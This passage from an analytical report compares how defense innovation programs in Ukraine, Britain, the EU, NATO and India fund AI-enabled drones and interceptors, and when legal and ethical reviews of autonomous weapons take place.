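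A guidance module takes over near the end of a flight. The pilot picks a target on the video feed, and the software locks on to that part of the image and steers the drone the rest of the way. This helps because jamming is often worst close to the target, where the pilot would otherwise lose the picture. Because the module only follows a target that a person has chosen, the drone would count as semi-autonomous under the American definitions.

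In August 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Міноборони шукає розробників автономних дронів та систем наведення ракет* (2026) reported new challenges on autonomous drones and missile guidance under BraveTech EU, a program that Brave1 runs alongside a European initiative. Brave1's 2026 priorities also include swarms and, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*, low-cost cruise missiles that use AI. Competitions for air-to-air missiles and radars opened at the end of October (Militarnyi, *Development of Air-to-Air Missiles and Radars*, 2026).

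Ukraine's defense ministry also offers companies licenses for designs that the military developed, including the Octopus interceptor drone and terminal guidance systems for drones and ground robots, according to the ministry's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*. This is nearly the reverse of American data rights, under which the government usually can't pass a small company's software to a rival manufacturer.

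Interceptors have the best public record of these projects, though it is still thin. In an interview relayed by LB.ua's *Brave1 chief details new defences against Russian jet drones* (2026), Brave1's chief executive, Andriy Hrytseniuk, described a competition in which six companies shared more than UAH 1 billion for small air defense missiles, launchers, seeker heads and radars. A launch may cost no more than $20,000 to $25,000, while Russia's jet-powered Shahed drones cost $100,000 to $150,000 each.

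Brave1 is also funding several kinds of interceptor drones. Some have small turbojets, some have electric fans that cost about an eighth as much, and some are racing quadcopters that exceed 450 km/h. Six companies are building systems that approach a Shahed head-on, which leaves very little time to correct aiming errors.

By mid-August 2026, Ukraine's military had shot down four Banderols, a Russian cross between a missile and a drone, with a system that began with a Brave1 grant. Hrytseniuk didn't name the system or describe its guidance, so AI may have played no part in shooting them down.

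OnAlert's *Drones vs AI* (2026) reports that another Ukrainian system automates 95% of an interception, but it is unclear whether Brave1 paid for it. The figure describes how much of the work the software does, not how often the interceptor hits its target.

### What combat use shows and what it leaves untested

Combat is in some ways a better test than anything an SBIR company goes through. The users don't work for the developer, the jamming is real, and the enemy is trying to make the product fail. Feedback arrives within weeks, and a drone that can't find its target will lose customers on Brave1 Market. A few hundred missions show whether a product works at all in this war more convincingly than a Phase II demonstration does.

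Failure rates are much harder to estimate from combat than from trials. For example, nobody has published how many interceptors the crews launched to hit the four Banderols. If they needed forty, the system failed nine times in ten. Even if every launch hit, four successes in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%, because a system that fails that often would still succeed four times in a row about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

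Low prices make such failures tolerable, so there is less pressure to measure them. A defender who fires $25,000 shots at a $100,000 drone can miss three times out of four and still spend no more than the attacker. This is a sensible way to fight, but the calculation leaves out the damage a drone does if all four shots miss.

Units also choose when to use a product. Good crews may pick the newest interceptor and fly it in clear weather against the easiest targets, which would make its software look better than it is. When a drone misses, the wreck rarely shows whether the pilot, the radio link or the recognition model was at fault. A purchasing system that rewards proven combat performance will therefore reward skilled pilots, good weather, easy targets and reliable radio links along with good software.

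The largest gap in the combat evidence from Ukraine concerns hits on wrong targets. Units want to share videos of hits on Russian vehicles, but not of hits on civilian vans or friendly drones. The front line also has comparatively few civilians, and Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, so an interceptor with an excellent record there has never had to tell a Shahed from a light aircraft flying to a small airfield. Foreign buyers who plan to defend airports should treat "combat-proven" as evidence about hits and ask for separate evidence about mistakes.

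Ukraine could produce some of that evidence. A March 2026 resolution lets approved companies train and test AI models on military images through a defense ministry platform, without copying the data. Ukrainian companies pay nothing for the rights, and the ministry has 30 days to answer a proposal. Because the images stay with the ministry, it could withhold some and test every company's detector on them. Asters lists quality assessment among the permitted uses but doesn't mention any requirement that a model pass such a test before the armed forces buy it.

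### Ukraine's rules on autonomous weapons

Ukraine is a party to the 1977 treaty whose Article 36 requires legal reviews of new weapons. The duty applies in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, according to ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, so it ought to begin while a company is still spending its grant. Two ministry lawyers write in Articles of War's *Ukraine’s New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL* (2025) that the ministry's report on its compliance with the law of war covers the review of new weapons. They don't discuss AI or say how many reviews have taken place.

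The most specific rules for AI are guidelines for the Ukrainian forces, *Guidelines & Key Issues* (2026), distributed by the humanitarian organization Geneva Call. They define an autonomous system much as Directive 3000.09 does but go further on control, requiring a person to keep "meaningful human control" over both the choice of target and the moment of attack. The pre-launch checklist requires that the operator have the final decision on engagement, and a crew may launch only after it has confirmed every item or a superior commander has authorized the flight.

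On paper this is stricter than American policy, which requires only "appropriate" human judgment, but the guidelines are only "recommended for study and application". They recommend that each autonomous system undergo technical certification, an Article 36 review and a check of its emergency stop before combat. Under the guidelines, autonomous systems must stay out of densely populated areas except in cases of imperative military necessity, such as defending against an attack, which would presumably cover interceptors over Kyiv.

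One recommendation is that an autonomous system should return to base, shut down or destroy itself if it loses its radio link. This is hard to reconcile with what Brave1 is buying, because soldiers want AI to keep drones going when they are jammed. A guidance module that follows a target the pilot has already picked probably avoids the conflict, since it doesn't select targets itself, but a drone that searches for targets on its own would not.

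Articles of War's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* points out that a weapon already in service may need another legal review after soldiers modify it. Ukrainian units and manufacturers constantly alter their drones, and installing a new recognition model is a bigger change than replacing a battery. The terms that the fund added to its grant contracts in 2026 cover jobs, taxes, export controls and advance notice before a company transfers its technology abroad, but not autonomy or accuracy.

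### Partners who pay through Brave1

Foreign governments increasingly fund Ukrainian projects through Brave1, and some attach conditions. The EU's diplomatic service announced a €3.3 million program with grants of up to €150,000 and a first round on fast interceptors and radars (EEAS, *EU4UA Defence Tech*). Brave1 chose 12 companies and had issued 11 grants by September 2026 (Militarnyi, *Interceptors & Radar Systems*). Germany and France started joint programs with Brave1 in May and June, and the French program is worth €20 million (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

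Ukraine and NATO have a €10 million program for defenses against small attack drones and Shaheds, as Breaking Defense's *Ukraine, NATO launch new funding program to counter Russian drones* reports. Brave1 funds the Ukrainian companies, while companies from NATO countries get their money from a NATO fund that can pay only for non-lethal support. Finalists have to test their products in Ukraine, according to InVenture's *Brave1 and NATO allocate €10 million for anti-drone technology program*.

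NATO's non-lethal condition applies to the product itself, not to how it is used. Autonomous guidance is one of the program's priorities, and guidance software is non-lethal by itself, though it can be installed on a drone that carries a warhead. A radio sensor used to direct an interceptor is also non-lethal.

### Britain's accelerator and UK Defence Innovation

Britain's Ministry of Defence founded the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) in 2016 to fund ideas from companies and universities. In July 2025 the ministry launched UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), with a protected budget of £400 million for the year, to take over the work of DASA and several other innovation teams. DASA usually paid the full cost of a project and let companies and universities keep ownership of their inventions. Each competition set its own funding limit. In 2019, 18 projects on countering hostile drones received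 about £100,000 each, including one by Cubica Technology on automatically recognizing and targeting drones.

In September 2026 the ministry offered up to 12 British companies access to the dataset of Avengers, a Ukrainian military AI program, so that they could train models for drone swarms. The dataset holds more than six million object detections, and proposals must serve both Britain and Ukraine, according to Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine Avengers Battlefield Dataset to Twelve Firms* (2026), which does not give the value of the contracts.

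Battlefield images are far better training material than staged photographs of parked trucks. But many of the six million detections probably show the same vehicles, and the images show the landscapes and equipment of only one war. A British company would still need images from elsewhere to show that its model works in places like Norway or the Gulf.

UKDI has no general equivalent of Phase III. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, a ministry can award a contract for a prototype directly, but it can't use the same justification to buy the finished product in quantity. A ministry that wants to avoid a second competition can design the first one to cover both development and purchase. This takes more planning than Phase III because officials have to decide at the start what they might later buy.

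Britain's Ministry of Defence applies the same AI rules to projects regardless of which office funds them. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, requires every project team to assess ethical risks and update the assessment throughout the system's life. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. British policy therefore covers software that ranks targets on a laptop, which American weapons reviews can miss.

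Legal reviews are separate from DASA funding. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The process adopted by the UK for conducting 'weapon reviews'* (2016) explains that serving military lawyers on the staff of the ministry's doctrine center conduct them under Article 36. The article covers study and development, so a DASA project on a weapon could in principle be reviewed before anyone considers buying it. For that to happen in practice, someone has to recognize a £100,000 study as the start of weapon development.

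### The European Defence Fund and its bar on some autonomous weapons

The European Defence Fund pays groups of companies and research institutes from several member states to develop military technology jointly. Its original budget for 2021 to 2027 was about €7.95 billion at current prices. Small firms can join larger consortia, which receive a higher funding rate for including them, or apply to calls reserved for small firms. Recent reserved calls have offered up to about €4 million for research and €6 million for development, far more than Brave1's ordinary grants, though partners must share the money. The EU Defence Innovation Scheme also offers coaching, hackathons and help in finding investors.

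The European Defence Fund is the only program described here whose founding law excludes a type of AI weapon. Article 10 of Regulation 2021/697 makes projects ineligible if they develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selection and engagement decisions in strikes against humans. The regulation doesn't define meaningful human control.

Each part of that wording narrows the ban. A weapon needs only the possibility of human control, so one with both supervised and unsupervised modes might qualify. The ban covers only strikes against humans, so an interceptor that attacks only drones falls outside it. The text doesn't settle whether an attack on a tank with people inside counts as a strike against humans. An explicit exception also allows early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes, so a project that the ban might otherwise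 cover can qualify if its purpose is to stop an attack.

The European Commission reviews the ethics of each project before paying out any money. Applicants fill in an ethics self-assessment with their proposal, and the Commission screens it with the help of independent experts. Projects that raise serious questions get a fuller assessment. The Commission can impose conditions, and a consortium that refuses them gets no grant. The Commission can also check compliance during the project.

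Early screening is inexpensive and catches problems while the design is still on paper. But the experts can judge only what the applicants have written, because there are no error rates to examine and nobody is building the whole weapon yet. STORE, a project from the Fund's 2022 calls, is creating a shared database of military images for training and evaluating recognition software. The database isn't a weapon, so the project clearly passes, but a company could later use a model trained on such a database in a munition that a national government pays for. The Fund's ban covers only projects it finances, so it wouldn't apply to that munition. The EU's AI Act wouldn't apply either, because it excludes systems that serve only military purposes.

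Member states, not the European Defence Fund, buy the finished weapons. For the later stages of development, a consortium must show that at least two of them intend to buy the product or use the technology. The EU's 2009 defense procurement directive exempts from its tendering rules contracts under a cooperative research and development program between two or more states, including later phases such as production. A successful project can therefore go into production without a new tender, as under Phase III of the U.S. program, but only if governments have organized the cooperation, so a small firm with a good prototype can't use the exemption on its own.

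### NATO's DIANA

The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), funded by NATO member states, gives companies from those countries up to €100,000 for about six months of work, and gives some of them a further €300,000. The companies also get mentors and access to a network of test centers, which may be worth more to a startup than the cash. DIANA chose 150 companies for its 2026 program. It looks for dual-use technology, meaning products with both civilian and military customers. Surveillance has been one of its subjects since 2023, when its first challenges included underwater sensing and surveillance.

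NATO's DIANA accelerator does not buy technology for armed forces, so a company has to sell to each country under that country's purchasing law. Being chosen for DIANA gives a company credibility but no general right to a contract without competition. In June 2025, NATO's leaders agreed on a plan to adopt new technology within 24 months at most, which increases the pressure on national buyers but does not change their rules.

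NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability and a way to switch systems off, but each country is still responsible for the legal review of weapons. Britain and Germany may therefore each review a sensor that starts in NATO's DIANA accelerator, but the same sensor may get no review as part of a surveillance network that isn't classed as a weapon.

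### India's iDEX

India's Ministry of Defence has funded startups through Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX) since 2018. The armed forces publish problems, and the startups chosen to solve them receive grants that they must match with their own money. The standard grant is up to ₹1.5 crore (15 million rupees), with up to ₹10 crore under the iDEX Prime track and up to ₹25 crore under ADITI, a scheme for critical technologies, including AI.

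iDEX is most like the American program in how the ministry buys prototypes. Under India's Defence Acquisition Procedure of 2020, the ministry can buy a prototype that passes the military's trials from the company that developed it, without a new competition. Orders are tied more closely to the original problem than under Phase III, where any agency can later buy work that derives from an old award. An iDEX company works on a specific service's problem, and that service runs the trials.

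Big Bang Boom Solutions, a Chennai company and iDEX winner, later won orders worth more than ₹200 crore from the Indian Army and Air Force for counter-drone systems, over a hundred times the standard grant. Neither the trial results nor the extent to which detection depends on machine learning is public.

India has not joined the 1977 treaty, so Article 36 doesn't oblige it to review new weapons. In October 2024 the ministry published a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in the armed forces, which covers reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. Evaluators can test systems against it, but it is guidance, and the iDEX grant doesn't depend on meeting it.

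### When the review happens

The timing of a review determines what it can find. Before the award, a reviewer can stop a bad idea at almost no cost but has no performance to measure. The best time to demand error rates is before a purchase, when a prototype exists and the buyer can still decline to buy. By the time a crew is about to launch, the only remaining choice is whether to use the weapon that day. A follow-on purchase without competition also prevents the buyer from comparing rival products.

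The table compares the programs on both points. "National review" means that the outcome depends on the country that buys the product.

| Program | Before the award | Before purchase | Only before use | Can follow-on purchases skip competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIR and STTR (United States) | Foreign ties only | Legal review of weapons; senior review of some autonomous ones | Senior review can come this late for a purchase that troops have yet to field | Yes, through Phase III |
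| Brave1 (Ukraine) | Novelty, technical level and readiness | Codification, on the maker's own specification; combat trials can come first | Guidelines recommend legal review and certification | Yes, and most weapons purchases do |
| DASA and UKDI (Britain) | Ethical risk assessment can start here | Legal review; updated ethical assessment | Commanders' ordinary duties under the law of war | Only if the first competition covered the purchase |
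| European Defence Fund | Ethics screening and the bar on some autonomous weapons | National review | National rules | Yes, in joint programs of two or more states |
| DIANA (NATO) | No weapons review | National review | National rules | Depends on the buying country |
| iDEX (India) | Technical merit and fit with the problem | Military trials; AI framework as guidance | No treaty duty to review | Yes, after successful trials |
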